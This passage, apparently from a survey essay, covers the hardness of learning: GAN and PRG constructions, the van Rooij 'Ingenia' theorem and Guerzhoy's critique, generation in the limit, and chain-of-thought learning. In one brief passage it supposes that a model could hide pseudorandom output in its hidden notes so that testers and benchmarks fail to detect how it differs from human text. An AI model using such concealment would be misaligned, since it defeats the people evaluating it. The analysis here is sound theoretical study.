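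Complexity theorists have looked for such problems for decades. For threshold circuits of depth $D$, the best general bound that Chen and colleagues cite is a 1997 result that computing the parity of $n$ bits takes at least $n^{1+c\theta^{-D}}$ wires, for constants $c > 0$ and $\theta > 1$. The exponent approaches 1 very quickly as the circuit gets deeper. By their account, fooling discriminators just above this size would show that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve. NC¹ allows depth proportional to $\log n$ but only simple gates with two inputs.

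*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ as widely believed but unproven. As of June 2026, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), even threshold circuits of depth three had no strong lower bounds. In November, an OpenAI model may have made progress on a related question. Its paper on matrix multiplication contains an argument that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some $a > 0$. Earlier lower bounds for general Boolean circuits were linear. Outside researchers noticed the argument, but according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, independent specialists still have to verify it. Even if correct, the bound grows more slowly than any $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, and it does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

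### Other kinds of generators

Later work found related failures in which the structure is hidden in the data rather than the generator. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, Chen, Li and Li (2022) built close relatives of the Gaussian pancakes, again with one secret direction in $d$ dimensions. Even in that direction, the mean, the variance and the averages of many higher powers almost perfectly match the Gaussian's. A network with one hidden layer and fewer than about $\log d$ neurons per output can generate these data. The data are statistically far from Gaussian, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can detect the difference. Such algorithms see only approximate averages over the data. The proof uses no cryptographic assumption and covers most popular learning methods, but it leaves open whether another kind of algorithm could succeed.

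Diffusion models can have nearly the best possible training loss and still sample from the wrong distribution. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (Montanari and Vu, 2025) studies a target that is trivial to generate directly, by picking a list of numbers that are mostly zero and writing out the products of all pairs. A diffusion model instead relies on a denoiser, which estimates the clean sample from a noisy one. At high noise levels, researchers believe no feasible denoiser can find the pattern, so the best feasible estimate is close to zero.

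Montanari and Vu construct a denoiser that exploits this. During generation, its near-zero estimates never add a pattern to the noise. At lower noise levels, a feasible test can detect whether a pattern is present, and the denoiser keeps returning zero when there is none. The training data always contain a pattern, so this barely affects the loss, but the generated samples are as far from the target as they can be. Any sufficiently smooth denoiser with a near-optimal loss also fails, as did a neural network they trained. Here the training loss misses an error that a simple test would catch, since a discriminator could easily detect an output of nearly all zeros.

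Hardness results also exist for generation by any method. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) studies physics models of interacting magnets and finds a range where a learner can efficiently estimate a model's parameters but cannot efficiently learn to produce samples. Conversely, *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) uses pseudorandom functions to build a class where learning to generate samples is easy, but predicting labels one after another is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. So a proof that prediction is hard does not by itself show that generation is hard.

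### What follows for language models

The GAN theorem shows that a deceptive generator exists, but Chen and colleagues think natural training is quite unlikely to produce theirs, whose weights contain a deliberately inserted PRG. They suggest that training itself may steer generators away from such solutions, and the theorem does not rule this out.

The construction also needs a generator whose sample probabilities are hard to compute, which an ordinary language model is not. A GAN's generator only produces samples, and computing the probability of a given sample may be infeasible, whereas a language model gives an explicit probability for every document. If the target's probabilities are also easy to compute, as they are for coin tosses, a tester can compare the two and answer "yes" whenever the model's is higher. The advantage of this test is exactly the statistical distance, so a tester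 who can run the model can detect any large difference.

Nobody can compute the true probabilities of human text, so a model could still differ from human text without anyone detecting it. For example, it might print random characters where its training data had ciphertext. The argument also doesn't cover a model that reasons in hidden notes, because the probability of its visible answer is a sum over all the notes it might have written. Such a model could write a random seed in its notes and print a pseudorandom string generated from it, although next-token training doesn't obviously encourage this.

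Even if such a difference existed, it might not matter. Chen and colleagues note that people and software presumably run in polynomial time too, so samples that fool every polynomial-time test should be good enough for any use. They suggest that statistical closeness may be too strict a goal, and that a better measure would account for computing power. A negligible gap also stays negligible over any polynomial number of samples. At a fixed size, though, enough samples can reveal the gap. Among 40 million outputs of the 50-bit generator, there is about an even chance that two are identical, which would almost never happen with random 200-bit strings.

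The better reason to worry is that nobody runs every feasible test. A benchmark is a single bounded test, far weaker than the discriminators in the theorem. If a model fails on one prompt in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing the failure, with no cryptography involved. More prompts would fix that, but they wouldn't help a tester looking for the wrong kind of difference. Four trained networks found nothing in strings that a tester can identify with 128 guesses and some algebra. Similarly, people who rarely used chatbots missed signs of machine writing that frequent users easily spotted.

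## Is human language as hard to learn as the worst case?

Cryptographers choose the functions in their theorems because those functions are hard to learn. Nobody designed human language to be hard to learn, so it could be much easier. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is not, and presents a proof that no feasible method can learn human-like behavior from data, however good the data and the method.

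### The Ingenia Theorem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of any machine learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation $s$ and a behavior $b$ that a person might show in it, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A situation is a string of $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation $s$. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, that satisfies

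$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\bigl[A(s)\in B_s\bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and deliberately set a low standard for solving it. If two out of ten behaviors are human-like in each situation, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that by a non-negligible margin $\varepsilon(n)$. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

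The Ingenia Theorem is that no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomized algorithms. The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives random $n$-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a number $k$, with a promise that one of two statements is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts every label correctly.
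2. No program of size at most $k$, however slow, is right with probability above $1/2 + 2^{-n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

An efficient method for AI-by-Learning could be used to solve an intractable problem, deciding which of the two statements is true. The solver gives the method the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and sets $K = k$. The solver then runs the method many times, tests each resulting program on new examples and keeps the best one. If that program clearly beats guessing, the first statement is true. Otherwise, the second is.

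Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations and fails to meet even the theorem's low standard. They think the same is true of single abilities such as language or reasoning, because each must handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not learn human cognition piece by piece, because if the pieces were easy to learn, combining them would have to be intractable.

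Van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They also warned psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems.

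### Which distribution the proof is about

Guerzhoy (2024) replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that $\mathcal{D}$ changes meaning partway through the argument. In the description of Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behavior. In the reduction, it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample. A method that could learn only human behavior would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

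The original paper's appendix requires the method to work for any distribution. This requirement allows the proof to work, but it turns the problem into learning any efficiently computable function from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s to be infeasible.

The theorem shows that every efficient method fails on some distribution, but to reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that every efficient method fails on the human distribution. Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability. The general problem is NP-complete, but formulas with at most two conditions per clause are easy to solve, so nobody can call a particular formula hard without looking at its structure. Human behavior has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

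He also shows that the same reasoning would prove something false. The situations could be photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for testing image recognition, and the behaviors could be their labels. The mathematics would be the same, so the proof would show that no feasible method can learn to label these photographs better than chance, but neural networks learned to do so years ago. The proof would apply equally to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which takes a few lines of code.

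Language provides an even simpler counterexample. Suppose the situation is a piece of English text, the behavior is the next word, and only the word the writer used counts as human-like. With 50,000 words to choose from, random guessing is right 0.002% of the time. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so a program that always answers "the" is right about 5% of the time and easily passes the theorem's standard. That standard only requires beating chance, which is far easier than writing like a human. Such a low standard makes the hardness result stronger for arbitrary distributions, but it also makes it easier to show that the result does not hold for a particular distribution such as English.

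The limit on program length is another gap. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, only programs of size up to $k$ are sure to fail, and a longer one might do well. A method that returned longer programs could not reliably tell the two cases apart, so the reduction does not rule it out. This gap matters because engineers do not need the shortest possible program. Pseudorandom functions (PRFs) would close it, because under a cryptographic assumption they are hard to learn with hypotheses of any polynomial size, but they would not help with the distribution.

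Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported a more careful version of the theorem from one of van Rooij's talks. In that version, learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". ImageNet and the brightness task show how much such assumptions can affect the difficulty of learning.

### What a repaired proof would need

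Repairing the proof would first require defining human-like behavior mathematically. Guerzhoy considers the reply that people are so versatile that their behavior is almost arbitrary. He would find a proof of this very interesting, but the paper does not contain one. It requires only that an efficient program can sample $\mathcal{D}$, which allows distributions full of strings no person would produce.

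A more promising approach is to look for a hard part within human behavior. A patient person can encrypt a message using pen and paper, and van Rooij and colleagues stress that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easier if the data include the person's written intermediate steps, and that the problem can become unnatural if they are left out. It is unsurprising, for example, that nobody can predict the output of a one-time pad without seeing the pad. He adds that the complicated algorithms people carry out probably also exist as computer code, and that a learner trained on that code has a much easier task.

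Encryption is hard to predict because the key is secret. Anyone who knows the cipher can compute the answer if the key is part of the situation. Without the key, other people can't compute it either, so a system that fails is no less human-like than they are. Only a system meant to imitate one particular person, including their passwords, would fall short.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Without this preference, learning is impossible. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible three-bit inputs, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Exactly two rules fit those labels, and they disagree about the eighth. Averaged over all rules, every learner predicts the eighth label correctly half the time. This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorems.

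In practice some rules are much more common than others, and a learner whose bias matches the common ones does well. Convolutional networks, which led to early success on ImageNet, apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. Guerzhoy argues that some learner might have a bias that suits human behavior equally well, and that nobody has proved otherwise.

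The most extreme bias is a built-in answer. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program $A$ exists, so a method that ignored the data and printed $A$ would immediately solve the problem for the human distribution. Nobody knows how to write that method, but complexity theory would count it as efficient. A hardness theorem would therefore have to cover a family of distributions rather than a single one, such as those of all the languages people could speak, and show that no single method can learn every member.

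### Evolution and children

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve, such as uncomputability or too little network capacity. He finds that surprisingly many amount to the claim that models cannot learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. He then argues that evolution is a problem for the view that no feasible process can produce human-level language.

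If people are purely physical, then a physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps alone among a vast number of planets. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. Skeptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may therefore be assuming part of what they want to prove.

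This argument has weaknesses. Whatever system of communication our ancestors developed would have counted as human language, so evolution had no target to match. A learner has to match the language that already exists, which could be much harder, just as factoring a number is harder than multiplying two primes. Evolution also had billions of years, and it worked through survival and reproduction, not from samples of behavior. Finally, the evolution of language is a single event, and "exponentially unlikely" has a clear meaning only for a series of problems of growing size.

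Children are better evidence, because a child does have to match an existing language, and manages it within a few years by listening and talking to the people nearby. A language that children could not learn would die out with its speakers. If cognition is a form of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument, then a newborn's brain runs an efficient method for learning human languages, and Ingenia may use any method, including that one. So at least one efficient learner can learn human languages. This doesn't show that a neural network can learn a language from text alone, because children start with a brain that evolution shaped, and they can look, point and ask questions.

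Knowing part of a language also helps a learner work out the rest. Someone who knows half the common words can follow parts of many sentences and use them to guess new words. With a cipher, a person who has half of a 128-bit key still cannot predict the ciphertext without searching through up to $2^{64}$ possibilities for the other half.

### What is left of the claim

Guerzhoy replied in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered him. In the main text of their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest repeat the claim without addressing his objection.

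Some of the original paper's claims do not depend on the disputed step. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that cognition could be a form of computation even if nobody can reproduce it in practice. They are also right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees, and does not claim to have shown that learning from human data is tractable.

It does not follow that present systems must be decoys. Van Rooij and colleagues also cite experiments in which models stopped looking human under stricter tests. Those results are evidence about the particular models tested, and people can judge them without the theorem. Stricter tests on newer models could come out differently, which would be impossible if the theorem covered human behavior.

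### Generating a language without identifying it

Theorists also study language learning without probabilities, treating a language as an infinite set of strings. In 1967 E. Mark Gold considered a learner that sees the strings of an unknown language one at a time and must eventually settle on a correct description of it. He showed that this is impossible even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize. Many people took such results as evidence that children are born knowing something about grammar.

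In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed an easier goal called language generation in the limit. An adversary chooses a language from a known list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a string of the language that the adversary has not yet revealed. They proved that some generator succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

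Generation is easier than identification because a generator can produce valid output without identifying the language. Suppose the list has two "languages", the even numbers and the multiples of three, and the adversary has revealed 6, 18 and 12. All three belong to both languages, so the correct language is still undetermined, but the generator can safely output 24, which is also in both. However, a generator may succeed while producing only a small part of the language.

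Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem puts no limit on how many examples the generator sees before it stops making mistakes. Arenas and colleagues asked how many it needs. Suppose there are two languages that both contain every number up to 1,000, but above that one has only even numbers and the other only odd ones. If the adversary starts with the first 1,000 numbers, the generator has no safe choice left, so it needs 1,001 examples. In general, for a finite list of languages, the generator needs one more example than the size of the largest finite overlap among any of them to be sure of making no more mistakes.

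The overlap can be huge even when the rules are simple. Suppose two languages use the same $n$ symbols, numbered from 1. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol appears at most once in a string and each even-numbered symbol at least once. The second language swaps these rules. A string in both languages must contain every symbol exactly once, so the overlap has $n!$ strings, or about 2.4 billion billion for 20 symbols.

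Regular languages can be much worse. A simplified version of Arenas and colleagues' construction has four languages over the letters a, b, c and d. The first allows at most ten a's. The second allows at most ten b's before another a has to appear. The third allows at most ten c's before an a or b, and the fourth at most ten d's before an a, b or c. Each language on its own is infinite, and a small machine that counts to ten can recognize it.

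A string that obeys all four rules has at most 10 a's. They leave 11 gaps, each with room for 10 b's, so there can be 110 b's. The resulting 120 letters leave 121 gaps for c's, and so on up to a maximum of 14,640 letters. If a free bit, 0 or 1, follows every letter, the overlap contains at least $2^{14{,}640}$ strings. A fifth language of the same kind would make the longest string about 11 times as long. The number of examples therefore grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages.

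For context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matching brackets, no algorithm can even calculate how many examples are enough for any two given languages. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into two grammars. If the program stops after $t$ steps, the languages they generate have $2^t$ strings in common. Anyone who could calculate a sufficient number of examples could therefore work out how long to wait before concluding that the program will never stop. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

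These hard cases require languages that share an astronomical number of strings and then no more. Human languages do not seem to be like that. British and American English share an unlimited number of sentences, so a generator can safely stay within the common part. English and Finnish share almost none, so a few sentences are enough to tell them apart. No rule of ordinary grammar requires counting to ten. The closest parallels are special forms such as sonnets, which have fourteen lines, and bank card numbers, which have a fixed length.

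The adversary is also unrealistic, because ordinary speakers don't hold back every sentence that would reveal which language they are speaking. Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation may be feasible in practice if the finite overlaps between the languages that models encounter are small.

### Languages built from a random function

Arenas and colleagues count examples and put no limit on computing time. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, limit the computation and count the generator's mistakes. They use a random oracle, an idealized random function $H$ that everyone can look up but nobody can predict. Each secret seed $b$ of $\lambda$ bits defines a language whose strings are the triples

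$$\langle \lambda,\; i,\; H(b,i)\rangle \quad\text{for } i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$$

The generator receives these triples in order and has to produce new ones. With unlimited computing time, it never makes a mistake. After some examples, it can check which seeds fit them and look for a later triple that those seeds have in common. It can also produce a correct triple before the first example, because all the seeds agree by chance at infinitely many positions. For $\lambda = 2$, the four seeds agree at one position in 64 on average, but for $\lambda = 128$, finding such a position would be infeasible.

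For some seeds, a generator limited to a polynomial number of lookups per output gets, on average, about half or more of an exponentially long series of outputs wrong. More precisely, for every such generator there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, at every large enough $\lambda$, some seed causes more than $2^{c\lambda}$ mistakes on average in roughly the first $2 \times 2^{c\lambda}$ outputs. With $T$ lookups, the generator can test at most $T$ seeds, and its chance of producing a correct new triple is at most $(T+2)/2^\lambda$. For a 128-bit seed and a trillion lookups, this bound is about $3 \times 10^{-27}$.

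These languages look less like human ones than any others in the theorems. Each "sentence" is a serial number followed by a random code, and no person could continue the series without the seed. As with a PRF, they are hard to learn because the learner has to search for a key.

Li and colleagues leave open whether any natural class, such as the regular or context-free languages, is hard to generate in this computational sense. Other researchers have shown under cryptographic assumptions that predicting the next symbol is hard for regular languages, but that result does not immediately apply to a generator that only has to produce valid strings. Results based on a random oracle also do not always hold for actual functions.

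### Looking for hard parts in natural text

Guerzhoy asks that anyone who finds an unlearnable part of human behavior also show that it is interesting in itself. A mathematical proof could meet this condition by reducing a standard hard problem to an everyday task. For example, it could show that a model able to answer questions people really ask could also factor large numbers. A model able to answer the factoring prompt could do so too, but hardly anyone writes about the factors of random 600-digit numbers.

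Experiments could measure how much harder training becomes as a problem grows. In the cellular automaton experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. A similar experiment on natural text could use mysteries in which the reader has to combine two clues, then three, then four. If each extra clue multiplied the computation needed for training, even for networks that could easily represent the solution, that would be evidence that part of language is hard to learn. It would not be proof, because a learner with a different inductive bias might find a shortcut.

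The general trend gives some reason to doubt that such parts are common. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. We would expect this pattern if the hardest problems were mostly ones people had made hard on purpose. But this is an informal observation, and it could miss a narrow human ability that nobody has tested.

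Such an ability might depend on something that all human brains share but that text does not reveal, much like a secret key. To find it, researchers could look for questions on which people agree without consulting each other, even in new cases, and then train models on millions of the answers. If every model stayed at chance on new questions while people kept agreeing, that would be strong evidence that language has a hard part that matters. Suppose instead that people agreed with each other 95% of the time and a model agreed with them 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model would still differ from people, but it would have learned much of what a secure PRF would have hidden.

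## Do worked steps and direct queries remove the hardness?

In most hardness theorems, the learner receives only inputs and final answers. Real data can also include worked solutions, which show how the writer reached the answer, and anyone with access to a finished model can choose what to ask it. Either kind of extra information can make a very hard learning problem easy.

### Sparse parity with and without running totals

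Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and its label is the sum modulo 2 of the bits in 10 hidden positions. Learning theorists call this problem sparse parity. There are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, and each wrong choice predicts a random example's label correctly half the time. With 54 examples, the chance that any wrong choice matches every label is below 0.1%, so the data are enough to identify the hidden positions. Searching for them is hard because a guess with nine correct positions and one wrong one still predicts the label only half the time, no better than any other wrong guess.

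Now suppose each example also shows the running total after each hidden bit. Each change in the total equals one hidden bit, so the learner can look for the position that matches the change in every example. Twenty examples are almost always enough to identify the positions, and the search takes at most 100 checks per step, or 1,000 in all.

### Learning from averages

Many learning algorithms use only averages over the data, such as how often the label equals the seventh bit. Michael Kearns formalized this as the statistical-query model. The algorithm submits a function of the input and the label, and receives the function's average to within a tolerance $\tau$.

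To see why sparse parity is hard for such algorithms, write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$. The label is then $\chi_S(x)$, the product of the bits in the hidden positions $S$. The useful part of any query is the average of $g(x)\chi_S(x)$ for some function $g$ with values between $-1$ and $1$. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, and it follows that

$$\sum_S \bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)]\bigr)^2 \le 1.$$

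At most $1/\tau^2$ choices of $S$ can therefore give an average further than $\tau$ from zero. For every other choice, "zero" is an acceptable reply, and that reply rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ choices. At $\tau = 0.001$, each such reply rules out at most a million choices, so finding the right one could take 17 million queries.

Gradient descent also works from averages. At each step it computes, for every weight, the average effect of a small change in that weight on the loss. Noise, rounding and limited batches of data make these averages inexact, so each weight contributes roughly one statistical query per step. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) notes that variants of gradient descent need on the order of $2^n$ steps when the hidden set can be any subset of $n$ bits. The bound can be weak when the hidden set is small. A network with a million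 weights makes a million queries per step, so the bound only rules out success in fewer than 17 steps for 10 hidden bits out of 100, compared with fewer than 500 million steps for 20 hidden bits.

Gaussian elimination solves parity without noise, here in about a million bit operations, so none of this is cryptographic hardness. Elimination adds individual examples together, which a statistical-query algorithm cannot do. If some labels are wrong, the problem becomes learning parity with noise (LPN), and elimination no longer works.

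The bound does not cover every form of gradient descent either. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that training on one example at a time, with precise arithmetic and a specially designed network, can imitate any efficient learner. More ordinary networks seem to struggle with parity. Bhattamishra (2026), in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, trained transformers to infer a rule from labeled examples in the prompt. The transformers nearly matched the best algorithms on several simple classes of rules, but did little better than guessing on parities.

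### Learning from full solutions

Malach showed how training on worked steps, or chain-of-thought supervision, gets around such limits. In this theory, the model learns to predict each token of a solution from the question and the tokens before it. If every step is efficiently PAC-learnable, so is the whole solution. Learning each of the $T$ steps with error at most $\varepsilon/T$ keeps the error of the whole solution to at most $\varepsilon$. For example, a 100-step solution is right at least 99% of the time if each step is right 99.99% of the time.

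The steps can be very simple. A circuit of threshold gates can carry out any feasible computation, and a linear predictor can output the value of one gate at each step. So for every efficient program, a linear model can learn to do the same computation from some set of worked solutions. But someone who can already run the program has to write out these solutions, which may be very long.

Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens the length complexity and shows that shorter solutions can require more computing time. If the sparse parity data gave a running total only after every second hidden bit, the learner would have to search up to 4,950 pairs of positions at each step. With a total after every fifth bit, it would have to search up to 75 million groups of five.

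In an experiment by Malach, a network with 775 million parameters and no attention layers learned to multiply four-digit numbers from solutions that spelled out the whole calculation. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison is weak evidence of how much the steps helped, because Malach's network trained only on multiplication.

Malach allowed a different predictor at every position, so the number of examples needed grew with the length of the solution. A language model uses the same weights for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, therefore studied solutions that come from repeatedly applying one rule. They proved that learning from full solutions takes polynomial time under three conditions:

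1. A single fixed rule from a known class produced every token of every solution.
2. Given any set of prefixes and the tokens that follow them, an efficient algorithm can find a rule in the class that fits them all.
3. The VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way, grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof is short. A set of $m$ solutions with $T$ steps each contains $mT$ prefixes, each followed by a known token, so the learner finds a rule that fits all of them and runs it on new questions. If the VC dimension is $V$, the number of examples needed grows at most like $V \log T$ with worked steps, but can grow like $VT$ with final answers alone, even for a learner with unlimited computing time. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, a 2026 paper, examines whether longer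 solutions need more examples.

In their main example, each new bit is a weighted threshold of the previous $d$ bits, with the same weights at every step. Linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time from solutions that show every step. If constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the same functions to even 51% accuracy from final answers alone. Kearns and Valiant derived the hardness of learning these circuits from the assumed hardness of RSA and factoring.

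### Correct solutions from different sources

Real training sets rarely come from one fixed rule. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi et al.) shows that hardness can return when several sources contribute solutions, even if every solution is correct and each source would be easy to learn from on its own.

Their proof uses the lattice cryptosystem from Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, which decrypts a ciphertext by checking whether a number lies in a "near" or a "far" interval. Two sources can both do this correctly in different ways. The first checks each far interval and writes 1 if the number is outside it, while the second checks each near interval and writes 1 if the number is inside it. If the first contributes only examples where the answer is "near", and the second only examples where it is "far", then the first source's solutions are all 1s and the second's are all 0s.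 These solutions contain no information beyond the final answer, so learning from them is as hard as breaking the cryptosystem, even for a learner that knows which source wrote each one.

Such a learner can still train one model on each source and run both on a new question. One of the two solutions will almost always be right, but no efficient method can reliably tell which.

Mixing the sources at random causes a similar problem if nobody records which source wrote each solution. The near intervals do not overlap, so a source that checks them writes exactly one 1 when the answer is "near". If many sources check the same intervals in different orders, the 1 appears at a random place in the mixture and again reveals only the answer. A modest number of solutions from any one source would be enough to learn the rule, but no efficient program can pick them out of the mixture.

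These results assume either that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers or that local pseudorandom generators exist. Two sources are enough when the source depends on the input. The random mixture needs a number of sources that grows slowly with problem size, although Joshi and colleagues suspect that two would be enough. In both cases, the solutions must also get longer as the problem grows, though only slowly.

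Learning becomes feasible again if the learner can request solutions. Joshi and colleagues give the learner a large set of questions with final answers. In each round, it selects a small batch, favoring questions its earlier predictors got wrong, and one source, which may change between rounds, supplies full solutions to the whole batch. The learner trains a predictor on each batch and combines them into a final predictor by weighted vote, a method called boosting. Higher accuracy doesn't require larger batches, and the number of rounds grows only slowly as accuracy increases.

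### Querying a function or a model

Sparse parity becomes trivial if the learner can choose the inputs. It submits each string that contains a single 1, and the answer is 1 exactly when that 1 is in a hidden position, so 100 queries reveal the whole set. Noise hardly matters if each repetition of a query has an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer. The learner can repeat each query 21 times and take the majority answer, which identifies all the positions correctly in more than 4,999 of 5,000 runs. Pseudorandom functions (PRFs), by contrast, are secure by definition against attackers who choose the inputs.

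A language model can give far more than one bit per query. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider a learner that can submit any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token. They prove that an efficient algorithm can use these queries to copy a model with approximately low logit rank.

Logit rank is the rank of a table with one row for every possible history (the text so far) and one column for every possible continuation followed by a candidate token. Each entry is the log-probability that the model gives the token after the history and the continuation, shifted so that the average over all tokens is zero. The rank is the smallest number $d$ such that every row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows. So $d$ numbers can summarize everything about the history that affects the model's later predictions,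 and each new token updates this summary through multiplication by a matrix.

A low-rank model can still be hard to learn from samples alone. For example, a model of rank 2 can print random bits followed by the noisy parity of the bits in certain hidden positions. It only has to store the running parity as $+1$ or $-1$ and flip the sign whenever a 1 appears in a hidden position. Learning this model from its output is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, but queries reveal the hidden positions one at a time.

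*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), by the same researchers, computed parts of the table for several open models from the OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba families, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations. It then examined the table's singular values, which measure how much each additional dimension contributes. In OLMo-7b, the $i$-th singular value fell roughly as $i^{-0.536}$, and for most models the exponent was slightly above 1/2. When the exponent is above 1/2, some fixed rank achieves any given accuracy however large the table becomes. When it is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the table, whose size is exponential in the length of the text. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374 before training, so the low-rank structure came from training.

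A fixed rank can still be enormous. With an exponent of 0.536, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation falls as $r^{-0.036}$, so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by more than 200 million. The learning theorem instead uses the average error per entry. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it requires multiplying the rank by about 1,000. The theorem requires the error to fall as $d^{-C}$ for a sufficiently large constant $C$, so it does not apply to the models as measured.

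Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a small model of children's stories. The resulting copy of the model produced readable but odd text. In one example, a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".

The theorem also implies that a model printing random inputs followed by the outputs of a secure PRF cannot have low logit rank. Otherwise, the algorithm could learn the function from queries and so break it. The measurements suggest that trained language models make much more regular predictions than such a model would. But the theorem is about copying an existing model, and it does not explain how that model learned language from text.

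### Extracting automata from transformers

Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata are also hard to learn from labeled strings. A language model provides richer labels, since its probabilities after each prefix show which symbols can come next and whether the string can end there. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) proves that learning remains hard even with such labels.

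The construction starts with an automaton that accepts certain strings of $n$ bits and adds one more bit to each string. The new automaton accepts every string that ends in 1, but accepts a string that ends in 0 only if the original automaton accepts its first $n$ bits. For each of the first $n$ bits, both symbols are always possible, so the labels carry no information. The label just before the final bit shows whether 0 is possible, which is the same as whether the original automaton accepts the first $n$ bits. So labels at every position help only if they reveal part of the computation.

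Letting the learner test whether chosen strings belong to the language doesn't remove the hardness either. In Bhattamishra's example, the language contains every string that ends in a secret password, and each failed test rules out only a few passwords. But if the learner can have the model complete a string, the password appears at the end of the completion.

With both tests and completions, an algorithm can learn any finite automaton in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the completions. Bhattamishra's algorithm extends L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton by giving separate states to prefixes that behave differently when the same ending follows them. The extended algorithm succeeds if its automaton matches the model on nearly all the strings the model tends to generate, so the automaton could still be wrong about rare ones.

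Earlier attempts to apply L* to transformers were less direct. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximated the transformer with a model that has an explicit internal state. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objected that the resulting automaton describes this intermediate model and may not match the transformer.

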